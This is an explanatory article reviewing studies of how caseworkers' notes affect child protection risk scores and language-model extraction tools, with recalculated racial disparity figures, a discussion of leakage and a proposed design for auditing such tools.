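Suppose 10,000 children have notes, and that "belt" and "visit" each appear four times in one girl's notes. If "belt" appears in 100 children's notes, its weight for her is 4 × ln(100), or 18.4. If "visit" appears in 8,000 children's notes, its weight is 4 × ln(1.25), or 0.9. The method ignores word order, so "father hit child" and "child hit father" produce the same numbers.

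Field and colleagues began with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. In early tests, the structured data was outweighed when all of these words were added to the model, so the researchers trained a simple model on the notes alone and kept the 500 words most predictive of removal and the 500 most predictive of no removal. The hybrid model used these 1,000 words and the 818 structured features.

Both the structured model and the hybrid were random forests of 500 decision trees. The researchers flagged the 25% of test records with the highest scores under each model. They repeated the training 100 times on resampled data and averaged the results.

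They also tried two neural networks designed for text, which did worse than the random forest. One of them could use only the last 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a child's notes. Newer language models can process far more text, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well they would do.

### The results for all children

Adding case notes made the model slightly more accurate and most racial gaps slightly smaller. In the table, a positive gap means the rate was higher for Black children.

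| | Structured model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| **All 14,417 test records** | | |
| AUC | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| Gap in flag rates | 3.2 points | 2.7 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| Gap in false negative rates | −2.9 points | −4.0 points |
| **The 4,133 records with notes** | | |
| AUC | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |
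| Gap in false negative rates | −0.9 points | −4.4 points |

Adding the case notes improved accuracy only for Black children, for whom the AUC rose from 0.747 to 0.757, while it stayed at 0.750 for White children. Calibration was no worse with the notes. Among children with the highest scores under either model, the county had removed Black children more often than White children with the same scores. The 2018 audit of the AFST found the same pattern.

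Field and colleagues concluded that the notes did not increase overall racial disparities and "may actually improve them." They suggested that focusing on racial bias could distract from other dangers of using notes in risk scores, such as the loss of privacy and transparency. Families often know whether their records include a conviction, but they usually do not know what a caseworker wrote about them and cannot contest it.

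### The results for children with notes

The overall results include 10,284 records that had no notes for the hybrid model to use. These records cannot show how the content of notes affects children.

Among children with notes, the hybrid model flagged more of those whom the county later removed, which lowered the false negative rate from 40.6% to 28.2% for Black children and from 41.5% to 32.7% for White children. But it also flagged more of those whom the county did not remove, which raised the false positive rate from 33.4% to 43.6% for Black children and from 30.7% to 37.4% for White children.

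If removal is a good measure of danger, adding the notes helped the model find more endangered children but also exposed more families to needless investigations. Both effects were larger for Black families. The hybrid correctly flagged about 56 more Black children and about 27 more White children. It wrongly flagged about 144 more Black children and about 106 more White children.

The hybrid gave higher scores to children with notes whether or not the county later removed them. The average score rose from 14.5 to 15.8 for removed children and from 11.2 to 13.2 for the others. Field and colleagues concluded that the model treated the mere presence of notes as a sign of risk.

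It could do this because a child without notes has a weight of zero for every word. A decision tree that divides children by whether "visit" has a weight above zero mostly separates those with notes from those without. This helps predict removal, because the county removed about 20% of the children with notes and 12% of the others. But a family's score can also rise because a caseworker wrote about them last year, almost regardless of what the caseworker wrote.

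### Recalculating the flag rates

The paper gives the racial gap in flag rates only for all children together. The separate gaps for children with and without notes are not in the paper, but they follow from the precision and error rates in its appendix. The first step is to find each group's base rate, p. Rearranging the formula that links the error measures gives:

p/(1 − p) = [PPV/(1 − PPV)] × [FPR/(1 − FNR)]

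For Black children with notes, the structured model had a precision (PPV) of 36.42%, a false positive rate of 33.42% and a false negative rate of 40.55%. The odds of removal, p/(1 − p), are therefore 0.573 × 0.562, or 0.322, so p, the share of children removed, is 24.4%. The hybrid model's figures also give 24.4%, because this share does not depend on the model.

The flag rate is then p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. For the same children, the structured model's rate is 0.244 × 0.5945 + 0.756 × 0.3342, or 39.8%.

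The rates for children without notes come from subtraction. The structured model flagged about 1,859 of the 6,841 Black children, including 748 of the 1,880 with notes. That leaves about 1,111 flagged among the 4,961 without notes, a rate of 22.4%. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Share flagged (calculated from the published rates) | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
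|---|---|---|---|
| With notes, structured model | 39.8% | 35.1% | 4.6 |
| With notes, hybrid model | 50.4% | 42.1% | 8.3 |
| Without notes, structured model | 22.4% | 18.5% | 3.9 |
| Without notes, hybrid model | 18.0% | 15.4% | 2.6 |
| All, structured model | 27.2% | 24.0% | 3.2 |
| All, hybrid model | 26.9% | 24.2% | 2.7 |

The last two rows match the gaps that Field and colleagues published, 3.18 and 2.73 points. The calculation also reproduces their figures for the racial make-up of the flagged group, so the method appears sound.

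Adding notes nearly doubled the gap among children who had them and narrowed it among children who did not. The gap narrowed for children without notes because the hybrid flags the same total number of children as the score without notes, so when it flags more children with notes, it has to flag fewer without them. Among children without notes, the hybrid also missed a larger share of those whom the county later removed, by about 6 percentage points for Black children and 7 for White children.

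The overall gap also depends on who has notes. In the test data, 33% of White children had them, compared with 27% of Black children. Having notes makes a flag more likely, so this difference raises White children's overall flag rate and narrows the gap. If 30% of each group had notes and the flag rates in the table stayed the same, the overall gap would be 4.1 points with the structured model and 4.3 with the hybrid, so the hybrid would no longer have the smaller gap.

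In a county where Black children more often have notes, the same hybrid could widen the overall gap. If the two shares were reversed, so that 33% of Black children and 27% of White children had notes, the gap would grow from 5.0 to 5.9 points. These figures are only illustrative, because a model trained in such a county would learn different weights.

The published conclusion is therefore correct for this county's children as a whole, but it does not show that the content of the notes is neutral. Field and colleagues reported the wider gap in false positives among children with notes, and they warned that results might differ for other models or parts of the data. But in summarizing their results as "little evidence of exacerbated racial bias in risk prediction", they gave too little weight to the children with notes.

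The wider flag gap does not prove bias either, because it is almost the same as the gap in removals. The county removed 24.4% of the Black children with notes and 15.9% of the White children with notes, a difference of 8.4 points before rounding. A flag from the hybrid was also still more likely to be right for a Black child (35%) than for a White child (25%). The notes may have helped the model detect a real difference in danger or reproduce biased removals, and removal records cannot show which.

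Chance may also explain some of the changes. The paper's margins of error come from retraining the models on resampled data, so they are very small and leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of test children. A rough estimate of that uncertainty is 1 point either way for the change in the overall flag gap, which narrowed by only half a point. For children with notes, it is about 2 to 3 points either way, and the gap grew by 3.7 points. The growth among children with notes is therefore more likely to be real than the overall improvement, but siblings and repeated referrals make both estimates less certain.

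### When the notes contain the answer

The researchers used only notes from before the referral. Adding notes from the investigation that followed would have made the hybrid look far more accurate, but only because those notes contain information that isn't available at the time of referral.

Suppose a caseworker writes near the end of an investigation, "Supervisor agreed to open the family for services. Hearing on Tuesday." A model with this note can easily predict that the county will open a case, because the note records the decision. But the note doesn't exist yet when a screener decides whether to investigate. This is an example of leakage, in which a model's data include information that would not be available when staff use the model.

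In a separate test, Field and colleagues measured the effect of adding notes from the investigation. They trained models to predict whether the county would accept a family for services after an investigation. Structured data alone gave an AUC of 0.772, and adding the notes raised it to 0.861. For removal within two years, the AUC rose from 0.759 to 0.805. In the main experiment, which used notes from before the referral, the AUC for removal rose by only 0.005.

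The words with the highest weights help explain the difference. For the service decision, they included forms of "decision," "hearing," "service" and "crisis," and for removal they included "foster" and "placement." The researchers took this as evidence that caseworkers often use notes to document and justify decisions they had already made.

Leakage can hide racial bias as well as inflate measured accuracy. If caseworkers are quicker to open cases on Black families, their notes will contain the reasons they gave for doing so. A model trained on those notes will closely reproduce the caseworkers' decisions, including any unfair ones, and its predictions will look accurate in an audit that compares them with those decisions.

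Using only earlier notes removes the leakage but not the influence of past decisions. In models that used only the text of earlier notes, "decision," "custody" and "probation" were among the words with the strongest weights, positive or negative. A caseworker may have written in last year's investigation notes why they distrusted a mother, and this year's score may rise because of it. The higher score would then reflect the caseworker's judgment, but a screener might take it as independent confirmation.

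### Other comparisons

A smaller study found that case notes were of little use for prediction. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, studied 277 families at a Midwestern agency that helps parents reunite with their children. They tried to predict which cases would end in reunification, as more than 80% did.

The researchers compared case notes with two questionnaires instead of county records. Parents rate their own attitudes to parenting in one, and caseworkers rate the family's home, relationships and safety in the other. The researchers turned the notes into numbers using topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They then measured how much each family's notes concerned each of 19 topics, such as arranging visits or attending parenting classes.

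The most accurate questionnaire model predicted the outcome correctly for 86.4% of families, but mainly because it predicted reunification for almost everyone. It identified only 16.7% of the cases that did not end in reunification. The best model using notes alone was less accurate overall (70.2%) but identified 35.7% of those cases. Models that combined notes and questionnaires did no better than models using questionnaires alone.

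These percentages come from very few families. The published rates and sample sizes imply that 16.7% was one case out of six and 35.7% was five out of 14. The notes model predicted "not reunified" for about a quarter of the families in its test. Choosing a quarter of them at random would have identified three or four of the 14 cases, so five is barely better than chance.

The models also covered different families. All 277 families had notes, but only 145 had complete scores from the parents' questionnaire. Scores could be missing because parents refused, were in jail or had moved away, and such families may well have been less likely to reunite. Part of the difference between the models could therefore come from which families they covered.

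Moon and colleagues conclude that notes are unsuitable for predicting the outcome of a case and more useful for studying how an agency works. The data support only the narrower conclusion that 19 topics are too crude a summary to predict reunification in a small sample. The poor result is still striking because the researchers used all the notes on each family, including those written late in the case, when leakage would have made prediction easier. The study did not compare results by race.

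A larger test in England also found no consistent benefit from adding text. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organization, built models for four local authorities to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child's case would escalate after a social worker had closed it. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that adding text from social workers' reports improved some predictions and worsened others. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021), none of the 24 models reached the minimum precision the researchers had set in advance.

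Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, was surprised, because he had found a large benefit from text in earlier work in a single borough. He told Community Care that text is "particularly vulnerable to changing over time" as staff leave and agencies adopt new systems and ways of working. A word that predicted removal in 2015 may be a poor predictor in 2019 if the agency has since given caseworkers a new template.

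### How to test whether notes help

A fair test uses only the notes available at the time of the decision. For a hotline score, these are the notes that were in the system when the call came in. The date a worker entered or last edited a note matters more than the date of the visit it describes, because a worker who writes up a visit weeks later may already know how the case turned out.

The structured model and the hybrid should then score the same children, with the same target and training records, and flag the same share of all children. If the hybrid flagged 30% and the structured model 25%, the hybrid would miss fewer endangered children even if the notes added no useful information. The auditor should apply one threshold to everyone, as Field and colleagues did, because a separate threshold for children with notes would hide the shift in flags toward them.

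A third model, using the structured data plus a yes-or-no variable for whether the child has notes, would help explain any difference. If it performed as well as the hybrid, the benefit would come from knowing that notes exist, and the agency could get that benefit without processing private text. If the racial gap among children with notes grew only in the hybrid, the cause would be the content of the notes.

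The auditor should report flag rates and error rates by race separately for children with and without notes, along with the number of children in each group, because missing data can contribute to disparities. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), a study of another Allegheny County tool, found that racial disparities in housing services largely persisted after the county introduced a risk score. This was partly because data quality differed between racial groups and the county could not run the model for many people.

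An auditor could test the effect of dialect by changing the wording of real notes without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing "whooped" with "spanked," and scoring the children again. If many scores changed, the model would be responding to how people talk. The auditor could also test the models on referrals from years after those in the training data, to see whether the benefit of the notes lasts.

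The test needs many children with notes. With about 1,900 in each racial group, the margin of error for a change in the gap was roughly 2 to 3 points, and halving it would take about four times as many children. Where possible, the auditor should also check later hospital visits for injuries. If the extra Black children flagged by the hybrid were later injured as often as the extra White children, that would be some evidence that the notes had revealed real danger. If they were injured far less often, the model would more likely have learned from the notes to repeat caseworkers' suspicions.

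## Language models and information extraction from case notes

Case notes can affect a family even if no risk score uses them. In the county that Field and colleagues studied, the average case had 128 notes totaling roughly 20,000 words. A caseworker who takes over such a case has little time to read everything. Software can search the notes for relatives' names, work out whether "she" means the mother or the grandmother, label notes that mention drugs or violence, or summarize the file. If the software makes a mistake, the caseworker may unknowingly act on it.

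Agencies are more interested in tools that extract information from case notes than in adding notes to risk scores. In 2018 Allegheny County asked for proposals for software that could identify problems such as substance use and extended family members who could provide care. Field and colleagues found consistent racial differences in software that finds names, even though such tools seem safer than a risk score because they only organize information. By contrast, they found that adding notes to a risk score slightly narrowed its overall racial gap.

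### Finding relatives' names

When a court orders a child's removal, the caseworker has to find the child a home quickly, possibly with a relative. The county's list of people involved in the case can be out of date, so name-recognition software could help by marking every word in the case notes that refers to a person.

Field and colleagues tested four such systems, all free to download. They took the names of Black and White clients from the county's records, searched for each name in the notes on that client's case or referral, and checked whether the software had marked it as a person. They measured recall, the share of the names in the notes that the software found. They did not focus on false alarms, because a worker can easily ignore a word wrongly marked as a name.

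The table shows the results for first names in notes on open cases. The last column, calculated from the published rates, compares how often each system missed a name.

| System | Recall, Black clients | Recall, White clients | Gap in percentage points | Misses for Black clients relative to White clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaCy | 61.5% | 72.8% | 11.3 | 1.4 times |
| NLTK | 81.7% | 86.7% | 5.0 | 1.4 times |
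| Flair (OntoNotes version) | 95.2% | 97.1% | 1.9 | 1.6 times |
| Flair (CoNLL version) | 96.2% | 98.0% | 1.8 | 1.9 times |

Every system also had lower recall for Black clients when the researchers used full names or notes on referrals, with gaps of 1.1 to 8.5 points. All the differences were statistically significant.

A county could avoid most of the problem by choosing better software. The best version of Flair would find 35 more of every 100 Black clients' first names than SpaCy and shrink the gap between Black and White clients to 1.8 percentage points. But that version still missed Black clients' names almost twice as often as White clients' names. Black clients' first names appeared 6.7 million times in the test, so the remaining gap amounts to more than 100,000 extra misses.

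The systems tended to miss uncommon spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious" or "Ruby." A relative with such a name may therefore be missed repeatedly, even if she appears in many notes. If SpaCy missed 38.5% of names at random, the chance of it missing a grandmother in all five notes that mentioned her would be less than 1%, but it might miss a grandmother named Precious every time. The published rates are based on mentions rather than people, so they do not show how many relatives a worker would fail to find.

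The 11.3-point gap may also be partly an artifact. A search for "Precious" could match "precious time," and software that correctly ignored the phrase would be counted as missing a name. Full names mostly avoid this problem, and SpaCy's gap for full names in the same notes was 5.1 points.

Field and colleagues warn that missed names could lead a county to place Black children with strangers more often, at least at first, even when a relative is available. They did not measure placements, and a worker could find relatives by asking the family. Name recognition would not help find relatives whom workers mention only by an abbreviation, such as "MGM" for maternal grandmother.

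### Linking problems to the right person

A note might say that a father and his teenage son argued about drugs and that "he" agreed to treatment. The agency's response depends on which of them has the drug problem. Software therefore also needs to work out which words refer to the same person or thing, a task called coreference resolution.

Field and colleagues tested information extraction on case notes annotated by hand to mark people, problems (such as housing insecurity), treatments (such as housing services) and tests (such as school attendance records). Two systems with no training on the county's notes were too inaccurate to use. A version trained on 100 of the notes scored 67% on a combined measure of accuracy for notes about mostly Black families and 68% for notes about mostly White families.

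This version found slightly more of the problems in Black families' notes than in White families' notes (84% compared with 82%), but slightly fewer of the treatments (84% compared with 86%). A tool with this pattern could draw more attention to risks in Black families and to sources of support in White families.

However, the differences were not statistically significant, and the test used only 49 notes about Black families and 31 about White families, with 29 to 42 problems or treatments in each group. One more correct answer would have changed a rate by 2 or 3 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference in problems found is roughly 18 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a racial gap larger than SpaCy's.

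### Labeling risk factors

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can handle more varied wording than these older systems. Privacy rules generally prevent agencies from sending case notes to a public chatbot, so researchers have tested smaller models that run on an agency's or university's own computers.

*Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on summaries of Michigan child maltreatment investigations. The models classified whether each summary described domestic violence, substance-related problems, opioids or firearms. The study used 500 summaries for each topic. Earlier human coding or automated methods had identified half of them as describing the problem.

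They measured agreement with these earlier labels using kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A small model that reasoned step by step before answering reached a kappa of 0.96 for opioids, 0.93 for substance-related problems, 0.89 for firearms and 0.74 for domestic violence. The largest model reached 0.85 for domestic violence. With an even split, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.74 means agreement on 87% of summaries.

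Qi and colleagues do not break down any of these results by race. They warn that case records describe similar behavior differently across demographic groups, and that testing for fairness would require separate error rates for each group. An overall agreement rate of 87% could mean the same rate for every group, or it could mean 80% for Black families and 90% for White families if 30% of the summaries were about Black families and the rest about White families.

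The published error rates are also hard to interpret. When summaries are split evenly between positive and negative, kappa should equal the share of positives that the model labels correctly, plus the share of negatives that it labels correctly, minus 1. For the smallest model's labels of substance-related problems, the published shares are 0.95 and 0.75, which imply a kappa of 0.70, but the reported kappa is 0.39. It is therefore unclear whether the models more often miss problems or report ones that the summaries do not describe.

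Models can produce unequal results even if they treat the same words alike, because some problems are harder to label than others. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2026) added housing instability to the test in *Benchmarking Local Large Language Models for Child Welfare Text Analysis* and found it especially hard to label, since a note may mention only that a family keeps moving. In the county Field and colleagues studied, words about housing were more typical of notes about Black families, and words about opioids were more typical of notes about White families. If Michigan's records are similar, the models may be best at detecting a problem that is more common in White families' notes.

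In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) tested whether a local model could identify the specific drug in investigation records from a Midwestern state. When the model reported alcohol, cannabis, opioids, stimulants or sedatives, a human reviewer agreed 92% to 100% of the time, but when it reported inhalants, the reviewer agreed only 35% of the time. Words such as "paint," "gas" and "cleaning products" often appear in descriptions of a home, so a model could mistake a household hazard for drug use.

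When the model processed about 15,000 records a second time, its label for stimulants also changed in about 8% of them. Perron and colleagues propose using the labels mainly for research and for tracking trends, where such errors matter less. But if an agency saved the labels in its database, they could later become structured data for a risk score.

All these tests compare a model's labels with what a person or an earlier method found in the same text. If an investigator wrote that a father was violent, and he wasn't, a model that labeled the note "domestic violence" would still count as correct.

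### Tracking a family's progress

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned about keeping some families involved for too long. Two of the researchers worked at the agency. Caseworkers there agree on a plan with each family, which might include attending counseling, and record what happens in their notes. The researchers used a local language model to judge whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases showed work toward the family's plan, and compared its answers with labels that one researcher had assigned by hand.

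| Length of case | Agreement (kappa) | Irrelevant notes that the model labeled as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38% |

Longer cases were harder for the model because families' circumstances changed. For example, a plan might aim to improve how a father talks to his son, but the father might then be placed under house arrest and be unable to visit. The model often labeled notes about these new problems as relevant to the old plan. It also missed clues that a local worker would recognize, such as a hospital's initials.

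Some notes were difficult for people too. In one case, the plan called for a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between the parents instead. The agency's researchers saw arguments for and against counting this as progress. Moon and colleagues conclude that the tools can help workers find relevant notes but should not judge progress for them.

The results suggest how a racial gap could arise, although they do not compare families by race. A tool that works worse on long cases would make more mistakes about whichever racial group tends to have long cases. At this agency, the usual mistake would make a plan look on track when the family's situation had changed, so a worker might overlook a new danger or fail to offer help.

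### Adding summaries to a prediction

The closest test of how a large language model's use of case notes affects fairness comes from homelessness services. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) studied 471 people whom a nonprofit's outreach workers saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The models predicted the best housing each person would reach by 2021, on a four-level scale from staying on the street to permanent supportive housing.

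The researchers turned each person's structured data into a written description and gave it to a language model. In some versions, they added a language model's summary of earlier case notes. They tested two models without training them for the task, then fine-tuned the larger one by training it further on examples with known outcomes.

The researchers measured fairness by calculating how often the model correctly predicted each level of housing among the people who reached it. They compared each group's rate with the overall rate and averaged the differences across racial groups, genders and housing levels.

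| Model | Accuracy without summaries | Accuracy with summaries | Average gap without summaries | Average gap with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, not fine-tuned | 33.1% | 47.0% | 2.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Larger model, not fine-tuned | 23.2% | 30.8% | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Larger model, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 68.6% | 7.1 points | 2.1 points |

Lee and colleagues emphasize the last row, where summaries greatly reduced the average gap while barely lowering accuracy. The fine-tuned model with summaries was also more accurate than a random forest that used only structured data (61.2%). But in the two models without fine-tuning, summaries improved accuracy and widened the average gap.

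The test group was also very small, with 15% of the people, or about 71. The drop in accuracy from 70.2% to 68.6% therefore represents about one person. Only about a fifth of the clients were women, so the test group had roughly 14, spread over four housing levels. One different prediction could change the rate for one of these groups of women by 25 points or more. The results were also unstable. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model which variable was most predictive, accuracy stayed at 68.6%, but the largest gap for any group rose from 9.7 points to 47.

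The averages combine race and gender, so they do not show how much summaries changed the racial gap. Lee and colleagues say that racial differences were smaller than gender differences, and that summaries tended to narrow the gender differences. Even the versions without summaries used some information from the notes, such as whether a person had refused services.

Lee and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to longer or more narrative notes. The notes they studied were short and heavily redacted, with names and most location details removed, so they contained few clues to race. Child protection notes can run to thousands of words and quote family members. The outreach workers in the study were also writing about people they were trying to house, while a child protection investigator may be collecting evidence for removing a child.

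### Should agencies process the notes at all?

*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* describes two parents who were missing supervised visits with their son. They told the caseworker that they were trying to find stable housing, which they believed the judge would require before returning him. If a tool labeled the note "missed visits", the label would be accurate but would omit that the parents missed the visits because they were trying to get their son back.

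Saxena and colleagues object that case notes record workers' impressions and that parents have little choice about what goes into them. A parent who refuses a psychological evaluation or a class may look uncooperative, and at least one older risk assessment used cooperation with the agency as a predictor.

Families usually cannot see or contest the notes, and extraction software could make this worse. A caseworker reading a full note may notice that an allegation came from an angry neighbor, but a list of extracted problems may omit the source. The agency also gains an advantage if it uses such a tool to prepare for court and the parents' lawyer has nothing similar.

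Agencies already rely on case notes. At the agency that Saxena and colleagues studied, staff send the notes to the district attorney's office when they recommend returning a child to the parents. Banning software that extracts information from notes would not stop workers' impressions from influencing that decision. Workers would also have to search the files themselves, which they struggle to get through, according to research cited by Moon and colleagues. A worker who reads only the last month's notes may miss an aunt who offered to take the child two years ago, or a doctor who ruled out abuse.

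The objections apply most strongly to prediction, because words a family has never seen may raise its score. They apply less to a search tool that takes the worker to the original passage, particularly when the worker is looking for relatives. Perron and colleagues' model returned the phrases behind each label, and a reviewer judged 90.5% of them valid. Showing the source lets a worker catch a mistaken label, but it does not help if the original note was unfair.

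### The missing test

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of racial disparities in a current language model's predictions of child protection outcomes from case notes. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (November 2026) examines risk analyses that language models generate for child welfare, but it uses artificial records and no case notes.

Audits in other fields suggest how to design the missing test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gave models medical cases that differed only in the patient's stated or implied identity. Across 24 model configurations, it found none of the racial disparities known to occur when humans assess pain, and the few small differences favored Black patients. But the study did not test dialect, stigmatizing language or notes of realistic length, all of which matter in child protection.

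An audit's result could also depend on which cases it uses. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on emergency calls and found bias when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous. The bias largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. Neglect allegations are often ambiguous, so an audit that used only obvious emergencies could miss bias.

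A child protection audit could start with real notes and change only the names and other direct signs of race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses this approach for summaries of résumés, with 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Using many names prevents one unusual name from distorting the result. The auditor should also run each unchanged file several times, because a language model's answers can vary by chance.

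Suppose an auditor replaces typically White names with typically Black names in 2,000 files. The model newly flags 100 children and stops flagging 40, a net increase of 3 percentage points. Because the test compares two versions of each file, the margin of error is only about 1.2 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Changing names cannot reveal bias already in the notes. If a worker described a Black mother as "hostile" and a White mother who behaved the same way as "upset," the descriptions would remain after the names changed. The audit would also need to compare predictions with later outcomes for real Black and White children, using only notes that existed at the time of the decision. It should also check whether summaries of those notes leave out relatives, services or explanations more often for one group.

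Privacy used to be a major obstacle, because researchers could not send protected notes to the companies that ran the best models. Local models remove much of that difficulty. Qi and colleagues estimate that their small model could process 250,000 investigation summaries in about 292 hours, or 12 days, on one workstation. An auditor would still need an agency willing to share its notes and let outsiders publish the results.
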